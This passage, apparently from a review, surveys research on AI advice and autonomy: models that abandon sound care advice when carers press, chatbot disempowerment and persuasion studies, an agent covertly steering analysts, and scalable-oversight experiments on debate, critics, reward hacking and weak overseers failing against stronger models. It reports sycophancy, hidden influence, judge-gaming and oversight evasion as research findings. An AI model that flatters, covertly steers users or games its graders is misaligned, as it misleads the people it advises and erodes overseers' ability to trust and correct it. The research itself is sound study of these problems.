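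The third objection is that a tool trained on someone's words can also influence what she says she wants. Several bioethicists have suggested using a P4 while the person still has capacity, to draft an advance directive that she can correct and sign. This is the best answer to the first objection, since the decision would then be hers, but it also exposes her to the agent's arguments while she is making up her mind. The people in Singapore who changed their minds may have thought harder and done so for good reasons. One said that the agent had given her words for what she was feeling, and another that it was training her rather than the other way round. But a third complained that it was too agreeable and never challenged him, and people came round to the agent's view in nearly half the cases where it contradicted them, which is a lot for a decision about life and death.

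Sim and colleagues could detect this only because they had recorded each person's choice first. Anyone who uses such a tool to write a directive should also record their choice first, and keep it next to the final one. If the two differ, a doctor or friend could ask about the difference a week later, without the agent's text in view.

### When the carer is the one asking

Most AI advice about people with dementia probably reaches them through somebody else. For example, a daughter describes her mother's symptoms and says what she wants to do, and the adviser answers the daughter. The mother is the principal, but she takes no part in the conversation.

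Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*, tested how AI models respond when a carer wants the wrong thing. They wrote 450 cases from clinical guidelines, a third each about older parents, children and animals, and had a language model play the carer for up to five turns. The carer had no stated preference in some conversations and kept asking for a clinically worse option in others. Most of the models gave sound advice at first, but often abandoned it later. When Claude Sonnet 5's initial advice was sound, its later advice became inappropriate in 19% of the neutral conversations and 70% of those in which the carer pressed for the worse option. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 4% and 34%.

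The AI judge that scored the conversations was probably too harsh. Two medical trainees reviewed a sample and found increases of 20 and 17 percentage points, where the AI judge found 47. The simulated carers were also more stubborn than many real ones. But both trainees found an increase, so the direction of the effect is not in much doubt.

The models' advice hardly depended on whose preference it was. In 112 of the cases about older people, the researchers had either the parent or the adult child ask for the same inferior care. Inappropriate advice rose by 35 points when the parent asked and by 33 when the child did, a difference well within chance. When the child asked, the models seldom raised the question of what the parent wanted. They did so in 13% of the replies where the advice first went wrong and in 18% of the final replies where it had stayed sound. A care worker in England who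 decided for the parent without considering their wishes would break the Mental Capacity Act.

Telling a model to put the patient first helps somewhat. In the cases about children, it cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate of inappropriate advice from 57% to 42% when carers pressed in various styles for worse care.

Professional carers can steer the answer too. In *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, Kolb (2026) asked four models about fake bus stops, which some care homes install so that agitated residents will sit and wait for a bus instead of trying to leave. The practice may calm people, but it deceives them. Kolb put five versions of the question to each model five times, for 100 responses. Another AI scored the responses from 0 to 7 on points such as whether they mentioned the deception and suggested honest alternatives.

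| Model | Neutral question | Ward manager who wants to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 0.2 |

The drop is partly due to the wording. The ward manager asks for help installing a bus stop, and a reply to that request will naturally discuss ethics less than a reply to an open question. When a nurse under pressure asked whether to install one, the scores were still between 5.0 and 6.4. The test covered only one topic, no human checked the scores, and the judge was one of the four models. Still, a ward manager who has already decided especially needs reminding that the residents have not been consulted, and Mistral Large almost never gave that reminder.

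### Tools for people with cognitive impairment

Some people with dementia use AI systems themselves. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used medical chatbots, health apps, memory trainers and companions. They interviewed 31 of them directly and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14.

The tools protected their users by avoiding firm medical answers, asking for a relative's approval, cutting long chats short, and warning about recording and other risks. Some also helped people think for themselves, much as a good human supporter does. When one man lost his medicine, the system didn't guess where it was, but helped him remember by asking whether he had opened a certain drawer the day before.

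Other features took decisions away from users. When a 60-year-old man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, the app required face verification from a second person. Another man, told to consult his family about things he could decide himself, said, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." Almost everyone with mild impairment described some conflict of this kind. An American court at least holds a hearing before it takes away someone's control over their affairs, and English law requires an assessment of the person's ability to make the particular decision, but the app apparently applied the same restrictions to all its users without assessing them individually.

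Complaints became less common as impairment deepened, and were rare among people with severe impairment. Meng and colleagues warn against reading this as success, because those people may have been less able to notice a restriction or object to it. One carer said of a woman in her care that she "just does whatever she's told". The study's design may also explain some of the lack of complaints, since all 11 people with severe impairment took part only through a carer, and the researchers deliberately discarded carers' guesses about what they felt. But one man with moderate impairment, speaking for himself, said that the limits would once have made him angry and now suited him. So a restriction that offends someone at one stage can be welcome at another, and developers cannot rely on satisfaction surveys to tell which is the case.

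A better test is whether the helper has power over the person that she cannot check. McCarthy and Howard, writing about human supporters in *Supported Decision-Making: Non-Domination Rather Than Mental Prosthesis*, argue that this matters more than whether the helper acts as a mental prosthesis, extending her will as an artificial leg extends her body. The philosophers Silvers and Francis describe a good supporter in those terms, and the description seems to suit software, which cannot inherit from the person it helps. On McCarthy and Howard's account, the person must be able to contest both the decision and the helper's role in it, have regular chances to confirm that she still wants this helper, and be free to refuse without giving a reason. Other people should watch for signs of objection and take them seriously, even if she cannot put her objection into words.

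The reminder app fails this test because its user could not overrule it without a relative. An adviser that defers to whichever family member is typing also fails. To pass, the widow's system would need an off switch that works without a scan of her daughter's face, and regular visits from someone outside the family who asks whether she wants to keep using it. Once she can no longer answer, the visitor could still notice whether she pushes the tablet away.

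## How people use AI advice and how far it moves them

Most people who take advice from AI systems have no cognitive impairment, and nobody checks whether they still want the help. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large study of how the advice affects them. It covers about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

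### A week of conversations with Claude

Sharma and colleagues call a conversation disempowering if it leaves someone with less accurate beliefs, with value judgements that are not their own, or with actions that don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows whether this happened, so they measured the potential for it. One AI model removed conversations where the problem rarely arises, such as purely technical ones. Another, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe.

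For beliefs, a mild case is Claude leaving a mistaken statistic uncorrected, and a severe case is Claude confirming a delusion. For values, a mild case is someone occasionally asking Claude's opinion, and a severe case is someone trusting only Claude's moral guidance. For actions, a mild case is someone asking "should I send this now?", and a severe case is someone handing over many decisions in different parts of life.

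Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 70 and 1 in 50 for each kind. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software. The figure for business and finance was only a little over 1%, but the widow's choice between a flat near her daughter and her sister's house on the coast is as much about relationships as money.

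In one pattern the study describes, people had Claude write their romantic messages. Over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and instructions on timing, such as waiting three or four hours before replying. The users sent the messages with few or no changes and came straight back for the next one. In a related group of about 50 cases, people who had sent Claude's messages to partners or relatives often regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me".

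An English court would find little sign of pressure in these conversations. The users asked what to do or whether they were in the right, Claude told them, and they seldom argued. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval fell below average when people appeared to have acted against their own values, often because they said they regretted it. But people who had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave high ratings. A developer who relies on ratings to find harm will therefore miss cases where the user hasn't noticed it.

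In the same rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles with an AI system. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have had fewer ordinary failures to report, so troubling conversations made up more of the sample.

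The study cannot show how many people were harmed. Each conversation was graded separately, so the results leave out anyone who regrets a decision a month later and never tells Claude. The study covers only one company's product, and a Claude model did the grading. More than 95% of its grades were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A high grade also doesn't mean the advice was bad. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering.

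### Open and hidden persuasion

Experiments can show more directly how far an AI system moves people, by measuring their opinions before and after. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 conversations about British policy questions and charitable giving. In the policy experiments, people rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral topic.

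The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did, and the AI models moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, against 24% to 34% after talking to a human. In the charity experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by almost 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence.

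The AI models' advantage came mostly from volume. They replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had been coached on how to beat it. The total number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate ones. People could barely tell when a partner was making things up. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that AI models could raise belief in a conspiracy theory substantially as well as lower it. Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its case for the conspiracy, so much of the responsibility falls on whoever sets up the adviser.

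People also resist less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed a person did. Those who knew it was AI argued back less, apparently because they thought its position was fixed, and were persuaded more.

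*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert and open persuasion on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without telling them it was doing so. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, far less than the evidence above would suggest, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

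The contrast may be somewhat too large because the open conversation came at the end, so its effect probably had little time to fade. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they followed up five to ten months later. Still, the result fits Tadepalli's argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that the persuasive power AI models show in experiments has not turned up in real campaigns. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into a persuasive conversation, and most people don't go looking for one about economic policy.

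People who want advice start the conversation themselves. When the widow asks whether to sell her house, she begins a long, fact-filled conversation of the kind that moved people most, and she expects it to end in a recommendation. The effect fades, but that doesn't protect her, because it only has to last until she signs. So an open conversation just before a decision that is hard to reverse seems more dangerous than months of hints. She knows her house better than most people know economic policy, which should help a little. The AI models' lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points against 7.0.

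An experiment on household money suggests that such conversations affect what people do as well as what they think. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and had some of them discuss inflation with an AI assistant for up to five minutes. The assistant generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of the economics largely unchanged. They got a decision, but either received little of the explanation that a good human supporter would give or didn't retain it.

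It is less clear whether an AI adviser changes people's opinions when nobody has told it to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a clear effect when the model was instructed to argue a side, but none when it only gave information. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which used spoken conversations, opinions shifted even without such instructions.

### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

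Expertise protects people less than one might expect. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a trial with 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistics of working out what caused what. Each analysed data from a fictional farming cooperative with the help of an AI coding agent, then recommended whether to expand or stop an advice programme for farmers. The analysis required four choices of method, such as how to measure productivity, each between two defensible options. A coin toss decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

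The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. Many did not realize how much it had influenced them. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The agent was also randomly assigned a preference about the final recommendation, but this had a smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could have been chance. The agent's influence seems to have come mainly through the technical choices. Someone who controls only the last step, by insisting on signing the recommendation herself, may therefore leave most of that influence unchecked. The widow could reject the adviser's conclusion about her house but still accept its forecast of care costs, which makes one conclusion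 look much better than the other.

This influence was also hidden, and it worked far better than the covert arguments about economic policy. That is probably because the analysts had a decision to make, often without a settled view, and were discussing it with the agent. The agent argued openly for an option and concealed only why it preferred it, as an adviser would when recommending a fund because of a commission.

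The trial was small, and all the analysts used the same kind of agent. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report, notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. But choices about the analysis are unlikely to explain an effect this large.

The agent also made the work faster and much better, so an analyst who worked alone to avoid its influence would have lost those benefits. Among analyses done without AI, 55% had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the typical time fell from 90 minutes to 65, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report.

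Deference does more harm when the advice is wrong. In an older study of 50 professional mammogram readers, described by The Transmitter, the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used a computer aid. In flight simulators, pilots sometimes missed a problem because the automated system had missed it, or followed a false prompt without checking. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports error rates of about 55% when the pilots had the information to catch the mistake. Both results concern older machines that couldn't generate arguments for their advice. Current AI advisers are wrong less often, but they can generate 37 factual claims in support of a mistake.

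### Losing the ability to check

The World Economic Forum article also argues that supervising AI weakens the skills needed to supervise it. Someone who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI, and writes none, may become worse at noticing what a contract leaves out. The better the system, the more work people give it and the less practice they get. The article recommends that professionals regularly work without AI, as pilots regularly fly without autopilot.

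Some of the best measurements that bear on this argument come from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so differences between the patients or busier clinics may explain some of the fall. But a drop of six percentage points within months, among experienced doctors, is large enough to take seriously.

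The widow has less skill to lose, since she could never have forecast her care costs. But she could lose the habit of forming her own view, such as a rough idea of what her house is worth, before anyone tells her. Thompson, who sold his house with a chatbot's help, noticed a similar change in himself within three weeks.

### Warnings, delays and answering first

The simplest remedy is to warn people, but the evidence on warnings is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that people were less persuaded when a chatbot disclosed that it was trying to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a little teaching gives some protection. But in *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on talking people out of conspiracy theories, telling them that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable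 difference. Their belief still fell by about 9 points. The warning weakened the effect by an estimated 2 points, which could be chance.

These findings are compatible if a warning reduces the effect only slightly. *Just the Facts* found that only removing the factual evidence made the AI clearly less persuasive. That is a reassuring reason for a warning to have little effect, because the evidence against the conspiracy theories was good and people were right to be persuaded by it.

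Holding the AI to human speed and message length does more. When Hackenburg and colleagues did this, the AI moved people about 4 points less, out of roughly 14. They changed speed and length together, so either could be responsible. A wait of a few days between the advice and the decision would probably leave much of the effect in place, since between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025). But the wait would give the widow time to talk to somebody else.

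Designers have also tried making people answer before they see the advice. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) lists such "cognitive forcing functions" among attempts to reduce overreliance and cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. In that experiment, making people answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it reduced their acceptance of wrong advice more than simple explanations did. People who enjoy thinking hard benefited most. But participants liked these designs least, so a company competing for users has little reason to adopt them.

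Answering before seeing the advice doesn't stop people from switching either. In the coin-toss trial, analysts who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. Recording the first answer is still worthwhile because it shows when someone switches, as in the Singapore study of resuscitation choices, though it doesn't show whether the switch was a mistake.

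### When following the advice is reasonable

If an adviser is usually right, a sensible person will usually follow its advice, so a high rate of agreement proves nothing by itself. In an invented example, the widow's adviser gives her 100 yes-or-no recommendations over two years, and 90 are right. She might follow them all, or she might reject ten, either at random or with some ability to spot mistakes.

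| | Follows everything | Rejects ten at random | Rejects ten with some skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser right, advice followed | 90 | 81 | 87 |
| Adviser right, advice rejected | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Adviser wrong, advice followed | 10 | 9 | 3 |
| Adviser wrong, advice rejected | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| Good decisions | 90 | 82 | 94 |

She follows 90% of the advice in both of the last two columns, so that figure alone doesn't show how well she chooses which advice to refuse. When she refuses at random, she ends up worse off than if she had followed all the advice. Refusing helps only when more than half of the advice she refuses is wrong.

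That gets harder as the adviser improves. If 99 of its 100 recommendations were right, refusing ten would avoid at most one mistake and reject at least nine good recommendations, leaving her with at most 91 good decisions instead of 99. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad would do better on average to accept all of it, so it would be a mistake to tell her to be more sceptical.

But the table counts every decision equally. If nine of the ten mistakes concern which electricity tariff to choose and the tenth is the sale of her house, catching the tenth may justify many needless refusals. She should therefore save her effort, and any money she spends on outside advice, for the few decisions she couldn't afford to get wrong. The table also doesn't show who benefits from the mistakes. If all ten send her money to funds that pay the adviser's developer, they are probably not random. She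 is unlikely to see that pattern from her own account, but a bank or regulator could see it across thousands of accounts.

Somebody has to know which advice was right to fill in such a table. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that the usual measures of overreliance assume there is a right answer, and that the choices in their trial didn't have one. The choice between the flat and the coast doesn't either. The coin toss avoided this problem by showing how much of each decision came from the analyst. If the choice changes whenever the coin does, the analyst is adding very little, even if each choice is defensible. The harm may appear only when many people use the same model, because its preferences could then be mistaken for a consensus among independent experts.

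The widow can try a similar test at home. Before she accepts the case for selling, she can open a new conversation and ask for the best honest case for staying. If she finds it equally convincing and would agree to it just as readily, her agreement to sell is very weak evidence of what she wants. Selling may still be the right decision, but she should work out her own reasons for it before she signs.

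## Experiments in which weaker judges supervise stronger AI

When the widow opens a second conversation and asks for the best case for staying, she is using a rough version of a method that AI researchers have studied since 2018. The method is part of scalable oversight, which is research on how people can judge advice they could not have produced, usually with other AI systems doing part of the checking. Most of this research is about training, in which developers improve AI models by rewarding good answers. As the models get better, their answers become harder for people and older models to grade accurately, just as the widow has trouble judging the single answer she was given.

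### Debate and critiques

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers to a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI model. Suppose the widow's adviser claims that she will run out of money at 88 unless she sells the house, and a second system has to argue that she won't. Each system makes an opening argument, then replies to the other's arguments, typically for two or three rounds. The widow reads the transcript and decides which side is right.

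She can judge the dispute without following the whole forecast. If the second system challenges the assumption that care fees will rise by 6% a year, the dispute narrows to that figure, which she can check against past increases. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. An adviser with a false conclusion has to defend every step of its argument, because its opponent can refute it by exposing a single bad one.

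A critique is a shorter exchange in which one system answers, another checks the answer and writes down whether it agrees and why, and the judge decides. The critic is free to agree, so neither system has to argue for an assigned position.

Researchers usually compare these methods with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and the judge can often question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that people who use AI are mostly in this position, since they have one model's answer and must decide whether to accept it. But many experiments assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which makes it a much worse adviser than the ones people use. Comparing debate with consultancy can therefore make debate look more helpful than it would be in everyday use.

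### Early results and the performance gap

Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a long text. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success when they let the debaters read the text but hid it from the judge. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, and Khan and colleagues' judges were even more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. In Michael and colleagues' consultancies, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence, which an opponent would have had a reason to quote.

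*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of the advantage may therefore have come from finding evidence rather than from better checking. When Zachary Kenton and others tried tasks in 2024 where the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the gains were smaller and less consistent. The widow's situation is closer to this second case, because her adviser has given her the whole analysis and she lacks the skill to assess it.

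Other researchers left out the argument and looked at what a strong model learns from a weak teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure that Burns and colleagues used in 2023. Researchers train a small model on correct answers, have it label new examples, mistakes included, and train a large model on those labels. They also train a large model on correct answers, which gives a ceiling. The share of the performance gap recovered is:

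(large model taught by the small one − small model) ÷ (ceiling − small model)

A result of 0 means the large model is only as good as its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not reduce the large model's performance. Burns and colleagues showed that weak supervision can bring out abilities in the large model that its teacher lacks.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this measure for a model learning mathematics, with a weaker model grading its answers. The stronger model's accuracy peaked at 72.63% with the grader alone, 74.74% when the grader also saw a critic's objections, and 77.30% when an answer key replaced the grader. The critic therefore recovered (74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63), or about 45%, of the gap between the grader alone and the answer key.

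That figure depends on where the gap starts. Kenton and colleagues measured the gap from the accuracy reached by training without a critic, whereas Burns and colleagues' definition starts from the grader's own accuracy, 66.70%. By that second definition, training recovered 76% of the gap with the critic and 56% without it. So the weaker model's supervision was already fairly useful without the critic, which raised peak accuracy by only about two percentage points.

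### How success falls as the gap widens

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) found that a weak teacher improved a stronger model more when the two were closer in size. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic attempt to measure how a gap in ability affects supervision. AI models of different abilities played four games in which one side oversees and the other tries to defeat it. The overseer judges a debate, looks for the secret enemy in the party game Mafia, inspects code for a hidden malicious function, or tries to contain an AI system in a simulated crisis.

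Engels and colleagues rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning a game is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(points ÷ 400)), where "points" is how far its score in that game is below its opponent's. An overseer 400 points behind therefore wins about 9% of the time. But general ability improves skill more in some games than in others, so they estimated separately how much each side gained from it.

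For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate of oversight was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the code game and 9.4% in the simulated crisis. The higher figure for debate is close to chance, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Success rates generally fell further as the gap grew.

These estimates already assume the best number of intermediate steps, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to work, so if each of four steps succeeded 90% of the time, the whole chain would succeed only 66% of the time. The estimates are rough because they come from lines fitted to the results of simple games between models that are now old.

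The differences between the games will probably last longer. In debates on one set of general-knowledge questions, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the code game, the side hiding the function gained more from extra ability than the side looking for it. Debate is therefore promising where the judge is an AI model that developers can also improve. The widow's ability to judge won't change much, so better models would help her only by making the arguments easier to check.

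### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested how adding a critic affects a judge that can see the whole problem. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and a weaker one judged whether each solution was correct. The stronger model argued for its solution, either alone or with a second copy of itself acting as critic. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached the correct verdict.

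| Stronger model and judge | Change in judge's score, in points | Judge did its own checking, without and with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99%, 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67%, 53% |

The last two changes could be chance, and the third shrank to 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked its objections. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections as if they were testimony. Elasky and colleagues conclude that both conditions are necessary for a critic to help. Five pairs of models can't establish that, particularly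 since the successful pairs were also the most capable, but it is sensible to test for both conditions before relying on a critic.

In the same experiments, a single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, a second adviser arguing for its own solution helped less than a critic did. The widow would therefore learn more from asking one system to find fault with the plan to sell than from collecting several more recommendations. She would also have to look into the objections it raised, since two of the five judges looked into things noticeably less often once they had a critic.

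Kenton and colleagues found that critics helped more over a long period of training. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while fewer of them were correct, because the model was learning to produce whatever the judge would approve. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. That stability matters more than the two-point gain in accuracy, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

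The critic could also win the judge over with bad arguments. In early trials it won almost every dispute by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, but they acknowledge that critiques this short may not be able to explain subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, the critic often bluffed successfully. Letting the first model reply restored much of the lost accuracy, so rebuttals may be useful when the judge can't solve the problem itself.

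### Debate with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest large experiment with human judges. The researchers asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as supersonic aircraft or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Some people then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three short turns each, while others questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements. Afterwards they chose again. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half of each began with a mistaken view of the subject.

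Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After people consulted a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. They still became more confident in their answers, which should worry anyone who relies on one AI adviser.

The evidence for debate is weaker than the rise of 16 points suggests. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement may have been a drift back towards that level. The two groups finished nine points apart, which could easily happen by chance with about 100 people in each. Rahman and colleagues (2025) had earlier found that debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but the improvement was smaller.

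People's confidence after a debate gave some indication of whether they were right. Those who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. Pooling several people's answers also helped, and when Carro and colleagues gave more weight to the confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate as a group added nothing. The widow might do better to show the arguments to her daughter and her sister separately, and ask each for an answer and how sure she is, than to discuss the decision with them together.

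AI judges benefited less reliably. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Unlike the people, these models could already judge most of the statements correctly, so a debate could correct fewer mistakes and was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. The results provide little evidence about harder tasks, where the difficulty lies in a long chain of reasoning rather than an unfamiliar fact. The researchers also wrote the statements without having experts verify them.

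### Disputes the judge cannot settle

Debate works best when the judge can check the point in dispute. The widow can look up past care fees. But suppose the two systems agree on the fees and disagree about whether she will need care for two years or six. The whole recommendation may depend on this, and no one can settle it. She then has to choose between two well-argued guesses, and may pick the better-written one.

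A dishonest or mistaken adviser can also make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent cannot point to the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate to reduce it, in which one system breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The guarantees are mathematical, and in much of this theory the judge is an efficient algorithm that needs only a few human judgements. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead has the person do the checks, so its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out, and nobody has measured either rate for the widow.

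Another reply is to have the systems cooperate instead of compete, as in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), where they work together to reduce a disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify. This makes the judge's task easier and removes the reward for being persuasive. It would suit the widow, who wants to know what the disagreement depends on more than which system wins. However, if both systems make the same mistake, they will have no disagreement to resolve.

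### Two advisers with the same mistake

Suppose two advisers each give the wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 5.5% of the time (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). Their agreement is then much weaker evidence that they are right, even though each adviser is as accurate as before.

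| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| They disagree | 18% | 9% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong | 1.2% | 6.0% |

A widow who acted only when both agreed would cut her risk of a wrong answer from 10% to 1.2% in the first case, but only to 6.0% in the second, where she would also get half as many warnings. The same arithmetic applies to human checkers, including colluding ones like Lieberman and Van Holt, but AI systems can make the same mistake without colluding.

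Current models' errors are about this closely related. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the researchers' formula, the three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent judges would. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much as 2.2 independent judges would, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions.

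This is not limited to a few models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them. AI judges also underrated models stronger than themselves. They overrated weaker ones because they approved mistakes that they would have made too.

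Choosing a second system from a different company is a weaker precaution than it seems. It may remove a shared commercial interest, but in Hossain and colleagues' comparison, the errors of leading models from different companies were about as closely correlated as those of three Google models. Adding five smaller open models to a panel of six leading ones roughly doubled the independent information. But the enlarged panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone, so adding more independent advisers doesn't help much if they are inaccurate.

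Some of the correlation between judges' errors may come from the answer key. If the key is wrong, or the question has no clear answer, all the accurate judges will appear to err together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, and lists disagreement among the human raters as one possible reason. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of their labels at random and the correlation barely changed, but they did this with weaker judges that made many mistakes. For judges that are right 92% of the time, a few bad labels could account for much of the apparent error.

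*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) provides the best evidence for using several AI reviewers. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. Repeated runs of the same model found no more errors, so the benefit came from using different systems.

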